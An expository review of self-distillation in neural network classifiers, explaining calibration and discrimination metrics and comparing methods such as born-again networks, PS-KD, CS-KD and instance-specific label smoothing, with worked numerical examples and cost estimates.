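# Self-distillation and the reliability of neural networks: what happens to calibration and robustness when a model learns from its own predictions

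## Confidence, calibration and distillation: the basics

Self-distillation trains a neural network partly on its own predictions. In ordinary supervised training, every example comes with a correct answer, which the network learns to reproduce. In self-distillation, the network also learns to reproduce the probabilities that some version of itself gave to the possible answers. That version may be an earlier copy, an extra part attached to the same network, or the same model given additional information. Some papers call the method self-knowledge distillation.

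Researchers adopted self-distillation largely because it can raise accuracy. It also changes how confident a network is, and they disagree about whether that helps. Some expect training on graded probabilities to correct overconfidence, while others expect the network to repeat its own mistakes with higher confidence. Much of the dispute concerns two properties that are easy to confuse: whether confidence matches accuracy on average, and whether it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

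### How a classifier becomes confident

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

T is the temperature, normally 1. At that temperature, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At a temperature of 2, the same logits give about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, a flatter distribution with the classes in the same order. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

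The usual training label is "one-hot", which means it puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all others. Training minimises the cross-entropy between label and prediction, which for a one-hot label is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) shows that the gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Training therefore pushes the correct logit up whenever its probability is below 1, which is always the case when the logits are finite. Even after the network classifies an example correctly, it can lower its loss further by widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest.

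Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the effect of this pressure in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Late in training, the large network's test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on the same data got worse because its probabilities became less accurate. Guo and colleagues linked the problem to larger networks and weaker regularisation, though they did not claim to have shown that these caused it.

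### Calibration and discrimination

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. A reliability diagram shows this at a glance. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence, so that a calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

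ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.60 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. The sign of the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, does show this. Here the gap is 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11.

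If every prediction instead gets a confidence of 0.70, ECE falls to zero, because the network is right 70 times in 100. But the network has lost discrimination, the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. Someone who wanted to send the 40 doubtful cases to a human expert could no longer find them. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves a related result for models in general. Under ECE and the other calibration measures known before the paper's own, replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never increases the measured error.

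Discrimination therefore needs its own measure. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks and score the ranking by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC is the average of the error rates on the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on up to the full set, so lower is better. In one of their CIFAR-100 examples, the error rate was about 0.29 on all test images but 0.06 on the more confident half.

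Two older measures reflect both accuracy and confidence. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer, which is the training loss computed on new data. A confident mistake raises it sharply, and it has no upper limit. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, where the correct class counts as 1 and every other class as 0. Papers differ on whether to divide it by the number of classes, so their scores are not always directly comparable.

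The table shows all four measures for the example. NLL and the Brier score are computed only on whether the prediction is right, and ties in confidence are broken at random for AURC. The last row shows the results after each group's confidence is lowered to its actual accuracy.

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.60 (original) | 0.11 | 0.210 | 0.661 | 0.224 |
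| 0.70 for everything | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.300 |
| 0.80 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.575 | 0.224 |

The constant 0.70 beats the original on ECE and NLL, and roughly ties on the Brier score. Only AURC shows the loss of ranking information. It rises to 0.30, the overall error rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) gives as the baseline for ranking in arbitrary order. But AURC does not reflect the improvement in the last row, because the ranking has not changed. If a paper reports only a lower ECE, readers can't tell whether its model resembles the second row or the third.

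AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a model with fewer errors can score better without ranking its predictions any better. Geifman and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the best AURC possible at the same error rate, which is about 0.05 in the example. ECE depends on the number and placement of bins, so small differences in ECE between two papers mean little. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View…*, note that there is no agreement on how to choose the bins, that the choice can change the result drastically, and that the standard estimate is biased.

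### Two standard corrections

Post-hoc temperature scaling leaves the trained network unchanged. Guo and colleagues find the single temperature that minimises NLL on held-out data, then divide all later logits by it. If the example above had only two classes, a temperature of about 2.1 would turn 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.55, almost exactly the correction in the last row. Accuracy does not change because the predicted class stays the same, though with more than two classes the ranking of examples by confidence can shift somewhat. On CIFAR-100, the method cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% and took a fraction of a second to fit, which sets a demanding standard for any training method promoted for its calibration.

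Label smoothing acts during training instead. It takes a fixed share of each target's probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* sets the target to (1 − s) × label + s/K, where s is the share and K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and a share of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9001 and each other class gets 0.0001. The loss is smallest when the correct logit exceeds the others by about 9.1, so training no longer pushes the gap to grow without limit.

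*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared the two corrections using a 56-layer network and CIFAR-100. ECE was 0.150 without either, 0.024 with label smoothing and 0.021 with temperature scaling. In a translation model, label smoothing improved ECE but worsened NLL. Label smoothing can also worsen discrimination. In *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2020), it cut the ECE of a 101-layer network from 10.0% to 3.4% but raised its AURC from 0.055 to 0.096. The constant 0.70 in the example had the same effect to a greater degree.

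Not all networks are overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several newer image models are underconfident on data similar to their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016. A method that only lowers confidence would make such a model's calibration worse.

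### Distillation, and a network as its own teacher

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run a model. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) first train a teacher, which is either one large network or many networks whose predictions they average. They then train a smaller network, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities. These probabilities are called soft targets because they are spread over several classes instead of all being on one.

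Distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities because even those assigned to wrong classes carry information. A model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake one for a carrot. A one-hot label omits such similarities between classes. A good teacher's smaller probabilities are too close to zero to affect the loss much, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both networks during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

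"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network (the teacher) made 67 test errors on handwritten digits, while a smaller one (the student) made 146 when trained alone. The student made only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets. The paper also describes a student trained without any 3s. After an adjustment to a single number, its bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits.

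The student can also learn from the true labels. Let alpha be the weight on the teacher. As Kim and colleagues show, at a temperature of 1 the two parts of the loss merge into one:

loss = cross-entropy between the target [(1 − alpha) × label + alpha × teacher's prediction] and the student's prediction

Suppose the picture shows a cat, the teacher gives 0.70 to cat, 0.25 to dog and 0.05 to truck, and alpha is 0.4. The student's target is then 0.88 for cat, 0.10 for dog and 0.02 for truck. At higher temperatures the label and teacher parts of the loss stay separate, and Hinton and colleagues multiply the teacher's part by T squared because its gradients shrink by that factor. Label smoothing fits the same formula, with a teacher that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K whatever the input.

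In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same network or identical copies, so the obvious reason for distilling, a larger teacher, no longer applies. In the basic setting, the teacher has also learned from the same examples and has no labels that the student lacks, while its errors enter the target with weight alpha. If the teacher is the student at the current training step, the gradient towards the teacher's prediction is zero, which leaves only the usual gradient towards the label, scaled by 1 − alpha. Self-distillation is therefore useful only if the teacher and student differ in some way, for example in time, in depth within the network or in the information available to them.

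It is therefore surprising that self-distillation can help, but Kim and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which students matched or beat teachers of the same size. In their own method, the teacher is a copy of the student from the previous pass through the training data. Accuracy still improved, even though this teacher is usually weaker than the student.

### What "reliable" can mean

Claims about reliability can refer to at least three properties. The first is good calibration and discrimination on data like the training data. The second is robustness to distribution shift, which means that the network stays accurate and its confidence stays trustworthy when the inputs change, as when a network trained on images from clear days is given images taken in fog. The third is adversarial robustness, which means that the network still answers correctly after someone has slightly altered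 the input to fool it.

A method that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. Temperature scaling improves calibration on familiar data, but Hekler and colleagues found that it can worsen calibration when the data change. On the most heavily corrupted images, EVA, a recent model, had an ECE 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Temperature scaling also never changes the predicted class, so it cannot stop an attacker from causing a wrong answer.

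Researchers therefore test these properties separately. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trained 420 models to study confidence under shift alone. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) similarly trained a language model, Llama3-8B, on one set of questions and measured its calibration on three others. Other work studies resistance to attack, including an early proposal, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015).

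There are three main views of what self-distillation does to reliability. The first is that the teacher softens each example's label by an amount and in a direction that suit that example. This view builds on *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020), which describes distillation as adaptive label smoothing. The second is that self-distillation gives a single network some of the benefit of a deep ensemble, in which several networks trained from different random starts average their predictions. The third, sceptical view is that you can't tell from a network's own outputs where they are wrong, so training on them preserves the network's errors or makes them worse.

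## Ways a network can teach itself

Self-distillation methods differ mainly in how they make the teacher's prediction different from the student's. The survey *Categories of Response-Based, Feature-Based, and Relation-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2023) sorts them into those that attach extra parts to the network, those that alter the training images and those that keep earlier snapshots of the network. Most combine a label loss and a teacher loss as described above, but they require anywhere from almost no extra computation to several complete training runs.

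### Successive generations

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, finish training one network and then use it to train another of exactly the same design:

1. Train a network on the true labels until it stops improving.
2. Create an identical network with new random weights.
3. Train it on the same images, with the same schedule, to match the first network's predictions at a temperature of 1.
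4. Use the new network as the next teacher, and repeat.

The loss in step 3 is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's predictions, so alpha is 1. A variant adds the usual label loss. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet (a type of image classifier) had an error rate of 17.69%. Its student had an error rate of 16.69% when trained only on the teacher's predictions, and 16.93% when also trained on the labels. Students of all four DenseNet sizes did better without the labels.

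Self-distillation can still need the true labels. Furlanello and colleagues point out that their image teachers generally classify every training image correctly, so the teachers' predictions already contain the labels. Their language models, which predict the next word, were far from fitting the training text perfectly, and self-distillation worked for them only when the loss included the true words. With those words included, it lowered the larger model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 71.9 to 68.6.

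The benefit of further generations is less certain. Over three generations of students, one DenseNet's error went from 17.16% to 16.26%, then 16.30%, then 15.50%, while another's went from 17.69% to 16.62%, then 16.44%, then 16.72%. Chance explains some of this variation. Two first-generation students of the smallest DenseNet, which differed only in their random seeds, had error rates of 16.95% and 17.61%. That gap is larger than all but one of the changes from one generation of students to the next. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, the students of the largest networks were slightly worse than their teachers.

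### The previous epoch

Kim and colleagues avoid the repeated training runs by using the student from the previous epoch, or pass through the training data, as the teacher. In their method, PS-KD, the target at epoch t is:

(1 − alpha_t) × label + alpha_t × prediction from epoch t − 1

The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the current prediction, at a temperature of 1. Early in training the teacher knows little, so its weight starts near zero and grows linearly:

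alpha_t = alpha_final × t / (total number of epochs)

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the weight alpha rises to 0.8 over 300 epochs, so it is 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.4 at epoch 150.

The final weight is the method's only setting, and the best value differs between datasets. Kim and colleagues chose 0.8 for CIFAR-100 using held-out images, and 0.7 for translation. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they tried five values. The best, 0.3, gave an error rate of 21.51%, against 21.95% for ordinary training. The value chosen for CIFAR-100, 0.8, gave 22.40%, which is worse than training without self-distillation. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because a network learns from so many images during an ImageNet epoch that its predictions from the previous epoch are out of date.

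*Self-Distillation from the Last Mini-Batch for Consistency Regularization* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shortens the interval to a single training step. A network updates its weights after each mini-batch, a small group of images. In this method, half of the images in each mini-batch appear again in the next one, where the student has to match the predictions it made for them just before the update. The temperature is 3, and the label and teacher losses have equal weight.

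Part of the improvement comes from showing the images twice in a row. A 110-layer network had a CIFAR-100 error rate of 23.64% with ordinary training and 21.82% with the full method. With the repeated images but no teacher loss, the rate was 22.65%, so repetition accounts for about half of the gain. For a 32-layer network it accounts for only about a tenth.

### How the old prediction rescales the gradient

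Kim and colleagues argue that PS-KD makes training concentrate on hard examples. They base this on a comparison of gradient size under PS-KD and under a one-hot label.

Let p_old and p_new be the probabilities on the true class one epoch ago and now, and let q_old and q_new be the same for any one wrong class. The gradient with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which gives:

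- **True class:** p_new − (1 − alpha + alpha × p_old) = −[(1 − p_new) − alpha × (1 − p_old)]
- **Each wrong class:** q_new − alpha × q_old

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_new now and added up to 1 − p_old before. If none of the wrong-class gradients is negative, their sizes therefore add up to (1 − p_new) − alpha × (1 − p_old). This is also the size of the true-class gradient, so the total is twice that amount. With a one-hot label, the total is 2 × (1 − p_new). Dividing the first total by the second gives the share of the gradient that remains:

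rescaling factor = 1 − alpha × (1 − p_old) / (1 − p_new)

Suppose alpha is 0.4. When a hard example's true-class probability moves from 0.20 to 0.25, PS-KD multiplies its gradient by 1 − 0.4 × 0.80/0.75, or about 0.57. When an easier example's probability moves from 0.90 to 0.93, PS-KD multiplies its gradient by 1 − 0.4 × 0.10/0.07, or about 0.43. The hard example's gradient is about 11 times as large as the easier one's under one-hot labels and about 14 times as large under PS-KD.

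The factor depends on how fast an example improves, so an example that stays at 0.90 and one that stays at 0.20 both keep 60%. PS-KD favours hard examples only to the extent that they improve more slowly.

The derivation also requires that no wrong-class gradient is negative, so alpha must not exceed q_new / q_old for any wrong class. At an alpha of 0.4, every wrong class must keep at least 40% of the probability it had an epoch earlier.

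An example whose true-class probability jumps from 0.80 to 0.95 breaks this condition. The total probability on wrong classes falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so at least one of them keeps no more than 25% of its earlier probability. The formula then gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.20/0.05 = −0.6, but a ratio of two sizes can't be negative. In training, the target for the true class is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.92, which is below the network's current 0.95, so the gradient pushes its confidence down. For examples like this one, the old prediction limits sudden gains in confidence.

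A larger alpha makes the condition stricter. At 0.8, no wrong class may lose more than a fifth of its probability in one epoch. Kim and colleagues raise alpha during training because, they argue, examples differ less in their rate of improvement late in training, so a larger alpha is needed to preserve the effect. They also followed 100 CIFAR-100 images that the network classified correctly fewer than 50 times in 300 epochs. The network trained with PS-KD kept learning from these images and was less overconfident in its wrong predictions than networks trained with the other methods. This fits their explanation, but softer targets could also reduce overconfidence on such images without changing the relative weight of examples.

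### Another image of the same class

In Yun, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Class-wise Predictions via Self-knowledge Distillation*, the teacher has the same weights as the student but looks at a different picture. The method, CS-KD, works as follows:

1. Take a training image x and pick at random another image x′ with the same label.
2. Run the current network on both.
3. Treat the prediction for x′ as a fixed target, and update the weights so that the prediction for x moves towards both the label and this target.

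The loss is:

cross-entropy(label, prediction for x) + lambda × T² × KL(prediction for x′, prediction for x)

T is the temperature applied to both predictions in the second term. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. When the target is fixed, minimising it is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy, so at a temperature of 1, lambda corresponds to an alpha of lambda / (1 + lambda). Yun and colleagues tried temperatures of 1 and 4 and values of lambda from 1 to 4, which correspond to alphas from 0.5 to 0.8.

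Step 3 blocks the gradient through the teacher's prediction. Without the block, training could also lower the loss by moving the teacher's prediction towards the student's. The easiest way to make the two predictions agree is to give the same output for every input, and the block is meant to prevent this collapse.

A CS-KD target contains information about the class, but not about the particular image. If x is a blurred photograph of a beaver and x′ is a sharp one, the student learns to be as confident about the first as the network is about the second. The method therefore makes predictions for images of the same class more alike. It reduced error most on datasets with similar classes and few images of each. On photographs of 200 bird species, the error rate of an 18-layer network fell from 46.0% to 33.3%. On CIFAR-100, the error rate of the same kind of network fell from 24.7% to 22.0%.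 On ImageNet, the error rate of a 50-layer network fell only from 24.0% to 23.6%.

Kim and colleagues got worse results when they applied CS-KD to larger networks. With the settings from the original paper, CS-KD raised the CIFAR-100 error rate of PyramidNet, a 200-layer network, from 16.8% to 18.3%. They suspect that pulling all images of a class together can make a large network overfit, though they did not retune the method for this network.

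Related methods compare a network's predictions for two distorted versions of one image, or two predictions made using dropout, which randomly switches off different parts of the network each time.

### Earlier layers taught by the last one

The teacher can also be the output end of the network. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Be Your Own Teacher*, divide a network such as the 50-layer ResNet-50 into four sections. They attach a small extra classifier to the end of each of the first three, so that the network makes four predictions for every image. The last classifier, which the network had from the start, teaches the three earlier ones. Each earlier classifier has the loss:

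(1 − alpha) × cross-entropy with the label + alpha × KL divergence from the last classifier's prediction + beta × squared distance from the last classifier's features

A classifier computes its logits from internal values called features, and beta sets how closely the earlier classifier must reproduce these features. For the last classifier, alpha and beta are zero, so it learns only from the labels. Training minimises the sum of all four losses.

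Users can remove the three extra classifiers after training. The remaining classifier was not itself trained on soft targets, so self-distillation can affect its confidence only through the early layers it shares with the other three.

With self-distillation, the last classifier of ResNet-50 had an error rate of 19.4% on CIFAR-100, against 22.3% for the same network with ordinary training. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the extra classifiers only on labels, the error rate was 19.7%. Across this and three other ResNets, most of the gain came from adding classifiers, and distillation contributed only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The extra classifiers may even limit accuracy late in training, since training the last classifier further by the ordinary method added another 0.3 to 0.7 points, more than distillation had added.

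Yun and colleagues found smaller benefits when they re-implemented the method for an 18-layer network. The method lowered the error rate from 24.7% to 23.8% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 43.5% to 44.0% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Keeping the extra classifiers lets the network stop early and save time. The second classifier of the 152-layer ResNet ran about four times as fast as the whole network. Its accuracy was 78.7%, close to the 79.2% that the full network reached with ordinary training.

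### Running averages and accumulated predictions

Some methods average the teacher over time, for example by averaging weights. After each training step, the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, and no gradient changes them directly. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes DINO, a well-known method for learning from unlabelled images, as self-distillation of this kind. The student receives a cropped or altered view of an image and is trained to match the teacher's output for another view. Because there are no labels to keep the outputs apart, DINO prevents collapse by sharpening the teacher's output with a low temperature and subtracting a running average from it. *Lesion Detection in CT with Frozen Self-Distilled Features* (2026) applies DINO's successor, DINOv2, to medical scans.

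The other option is to average the predictions. Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, keep a running target for every training image and update it once per epoch:

new target = (gamma × A × old target + new prediction) / (gamma × A + 1)

A is the amount of evidence behind the old target. After each update it becomes gamma × A + 1, so each prediction adds one piece of evidence and older evidence gradually loses weight. In the CIFAR-100 experiments with convolutional networks, the first target is the one-hot label, A starts at 1,000 and gamma is 0.99.

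This design addresses a weakness of PS-KD. If a network fitted every PS-KD target exactly, the distance between its true-class probability and 1 would shrink by a factor of alpha each epoch. At an alpha of 0.8, about 11% of the distance would remain after ten epochs. The soft targets only slow the approach to the one-hot label, and the small probabilities that make them informative gradually disappear. In Adelöw and colleagues' method, a target stops changing once the network matches it. Averaging predictions over many epochs also reduces the noise from randomly cropping training images, whereas PS-KD uses only the latest prediction.

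In Adelöw and colleagues' method, the one-hot label still makes up 61% of the target after 200 epochs, although they describe the method as independent of the label after the start. By then the label's weight has fallen from 1,000 to 1,000 × 0.99^200, or about 134, while the weights of all the predictions add up to about 87. The target is mixed as if alpha had risen from 0 to 0.39. The method comes much closer to independence in the experiments where they replaced some labels with random ones. In those, they set gamma to 0.85 and the initial weight to 2,000, which reduces the label's share to below 2% by epoch 60.

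The accuracy results are good but uneven. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, the error rate was 23.9% with ordinary training, 21.8% with PS-KD and 21.6% with the new method, and the difference between the last two is within the variation between runs. For a 101-layer network on TinyImageNet, the error rate was 35.6% with ordinary training, 34.5% with PS-KD and 32.7% with the new method.

Other recent work gives the teacher extra information. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* is about language models whose teacher copy gets a solution or hint that the student does not. A later section examines this approach. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) trains a medical image classifier with two extra input channels computed from the image's colours, then runs the classifier without them. The paper calls this implicit self-distillation, but it is not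 self-distillation in the sense used here, because no teacher supplies soft targets.

### What the methods cost

A training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so one extra forward pass adds about a third to the computation in a step.

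Training successive generations takes the most compute. One teacher and three generations of students require four full training runs, and each student also needs its teacher's predictions. If the teacher runs a new forward pass for every batch, the total is about five times the compute of ordinary training. *Learning with Retrospection* (2020) left born-again networks out of its comparisons for this reason.

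PS-KD can either recompute the old predictions during training or save each epoch's predictions on disk. Recomputing them takes an extra forward pass and GPU memory for a second copy of the network. Adelöw and colleagues calculate that stored targets for all of ImageNet take about 2.56 gigabytes, and they measured no extra training time for their own method, which stores the same amount. For translation, Kim and colleagues used a second copy because storing a probability for every vocabulary word at every position in a large body of text is almost impossible.

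CS-KD needs a forward pass for the second image. Shen and colleagues also count a second backward pass, but the blocked gradient should make that unnecessary. Their method doubles the mini-batch size and halves the number of training steps, so total computation stays about the same.

In the best-known time comparison for extra classifiers, Zhang and colleagues report 5.87 hours of training, against 26.98 for conventional distillation, which includes training a large teacher. This doesn't show how much time the extra classifiers add to ordinary training. *On Self-Distilling Graph Neural Network* (2020) reports that its method took 0.80 seconds per epoch, against 0.62 for ordinary training, or 29% more. That network processes graphs, and the figure for image classifiers may be different. Some methods construct soft labels without running a second network, and these add even less time. The one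 in *From Knowledge Distillation to Self-Knowledge Distillation* (2023) added 0.01 minutes to an epoch of about ten minutes.

The table compares each method with ordinary training of the same network. Entries without a measured figure follow from the steps of the method.

| Source of the teacher's prediction | Extra memory in training | Extra training time | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished network of the previous generation | One more network | At least one full training run per generation | Unchanged |
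| Same network one epoch earlier (PS-KD) | One more network, or stored predictions | One forward pass per step, or almost none with stored predictions | Unchanged |
| Same network one step earlier | Predictions for half a mini-batch, plus the larger mini-batch | Almost none with half as many steps | Unchanged |
| Same network on another image of the class (CS-KD) | Second set of images and their predictions | One forward pass per step | Unchanged |
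| Last classifier of the same network | Extra classifiers and their features | 29% on a graph network | Unchanged, or lower if the network stops early |
| Running average of the weights | One more network | At least one forward pass per step | Unchanged |
| Accumulated past predictions | Stored targets, about 2.56 GB for ImageNet | None measured | Unchanged |

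## The view that self-distillation is label smoothing fitted to each example

Label smoothing moves the same share of each target onto the other classes, whether the image shows an obvious cat or a blurred one. Zhang and Sabuncu argue in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) that self-distillation also smooths labels, but by an amount that suits each example.

Suppose alpha is 0.4 and there are three classes. If the teacher gives 0.7 to the true class and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others, the student's target is 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04. Label smoothing with the same 0.88 on the true class gives 0.06 to each of the others. On an easier image, where the teacher gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the self-distillation target becomes 0.98, 0.012 and 0.008, while the label smoothing target stays the same.

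If this account is right, self-distillation should reduce overconfidence, like label smoothing, but it should also preserve the differences in confidence between easy and hard examples. It would then improve calibration without the loss of discrimination that label smoothing can cause.

### The teacher's prediction as a prior

Zhang and Sabuncu derive both methods from Bayesian statistics. They treat each image's label as a single random draw from that image's unknown class probabilities p_1, …, p_K. A blurred picture might deserve 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, even if its label is simply "cat". One draw says little about the probabilities, so the estimate also needs a prior, which describes how plausible different probabilities are before anyone sees the label. Zhang and Sabuncu use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for a list of probabilities. Its density is proportional to:

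p_1^(a_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(a_K − 1)

Given the label y, the most plausible probabilities are those that maximise:

log p_y + (a_1 − 1) log p_1 + … + (a_K − 1) log p_K

In the solution for a single image, a_c − 1 acts as a count of imaginary observations of class c, and the estimated probability of each class is its share of all observations, real and imaginary. This formula can't use information from similar images, so Zhang and Sabuncu train one network to output the probabilities for every image, maximising the sum of the expression over the training set. The network can then also estimate probabilities for new, unlabelled images.

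Label smoothing and self-distillation follow from different priors. Let m be the total number of imaginary observations per image. Label smoothing divides them equally among the K classes, so each class gets m/K for every image. Self-distillation divides them in proportion to the teacher's prediction for each image. In both methods, the training target gives the label a weight of 1/(1 + m) and the prior a weight of m/(1 + m). The prior's weight is the smoothing share s in label smoothing and alpha in self-distillation.

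An alpha of 0.4 therefore corresponds to two thirds of an imaginary observation. The teacher in the first example splits it into 0.47, 0.13 and 0.07. Adding the one real observation gives counts of 1.47, 0.13 and 0.07, and dividing these by their total gives 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04. As the teacher's temperature rises, its prediction flattens, and in the limit self-distillation becomes label smoothing.

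The full derivation also gives more imaginary observations to images with larger teacher logits. Zhang and Sabuncu leave out this weighting because the weights were nearly equal at the temperatures that worked well.

The weak point in the derivation is that a prior should not depend on the label, but the teacher has already trained on that label. Adelöw and colleagues, who base their running targets on a similar Dirichlet prior, argue that one image in a large dataset hardly affects the network's weights. That is hard to accept when the teacher classifies every training image correctly but gets one test image in five wrong, because it has probably memorised some of its labels.

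### Ten generations, or one temperature

Zhang and Sabuncu use two measures of a teacher's predictions on the training set. The first, predictive uncertainty, is the average entropy of the predictions:

entropy = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11.

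The second measure, confidence diversity, describes how much the teacher's probability on the true class varies between images. If f is the density of that probability over the training set, the measure is:

confidence diversity = −∫ f(c) log f(c) dc

A teacher that gives the true class a probability of about 0.85 on every image has low diversity. Diversity is higher if those probabilities are spread evenly from 0.70 to 1.00, even though the average is the same. The measure does not include how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, because the entropy of the full distribution is hard to estimate when there are many classes.

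In their first experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu trained ten generations of ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, on CIFAR-100, with alpha and the temperature set to 1. Test accuracy generally rose from one generation to the next and NLL fell, while the teachers' predictive uncertainty and confidence diversity increased.

Softer and more varied targets may explain the improvement, and they can be produced without training many generations. In the second experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu kept a single teacher and raised the temperature of its predictions. The resulting students gained far more accuracy than the best of the ten generations. Predictive uncertainty kept rising with temperature, but confidence diversity and the students' accuracy both levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5. NLL improved at first and then got worse, probably because the targets had become too unconfident.

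Zhang and Sabuncu take this pattern as a sign that diversity matters as well as uncertainty. But the evidence is only a correlation, since a higher temperature also raises the small probabilities on wrong classes, which Hinton and colleagues consider the useful part of a soft target. Accuracy might have levelled off because the students had already learned all they could from those probabilities.

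### Holding the average amount of smoothing fixed

In a more controlled experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu compared label smoothing and self-distillation at the same average strength. They trained ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and repeated each experiment five times. For label smoothing, they used a share of 0.15. For self-distillation, they set alpha to 0.4 and searched for the temperature at which the target for the true class averaged about 0.85. This required the softened teacher's probability for the true class to average about 0.625.

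Self-distillation was more accurate than label smoothing in every comparison, and its ECE was generally much lower. The overall pattern was the same when the average smoothing was 0.1 or 0.3. However, self-distillation changes both how much smoothing each image gets and how that smoothing is divided among the wrong classes, and these comparisons do not separate the two effects.

Beta smoothing, a method that Zhang and Sabuncu designed, varies only the amount. It needs no separately trained teacher. For each mini-batch, it works as follows:

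1. Run a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the student's, and rank the images by its confidence.
2. Draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each image from a Beta distribution, and sort the numbers.
3. Give the smallest number to the least confident image, the next smallest to the next image, and so on.
4. Build a soft target for each image that puts its number b on the true class and divides 1 − b evenly among the other classes.
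5. Train the student on a mixture of this target and the label.

Images that are hard for the network therefore get more smoothing. In the matched comparison, the mixture again put 0.85 on the true class on average. Beta smoothing was more accurate than label smoothing in every case except the ResNet on CIFAR-100, and on the bird photographs it came close to self-distillation. Its ECE was much lower than label smoothing's, and in most experiments it compared well with self-distillation's.

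In a control experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu assigned the random numbers without regard to the ranking. The targets were just as varied, but most of the benefit disappeared. The extra smoothing therefore has to go to the harder images, which supports the idea of smoothing fitted to each example. The result also means that confidence diversity cannot be the full explanation, because it does not depend on which images get which probabilities.

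In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a ResNet on a DenseNet's predictions and a DenseNet on a ResNet's, keeping predictive uncertainty and confidence diversity the same as in self-distillation. The ResNet did better with the stronger DenseNet as its teacher than with self-distillation, while the DenseNet did worse with the ResNet as its teacher.

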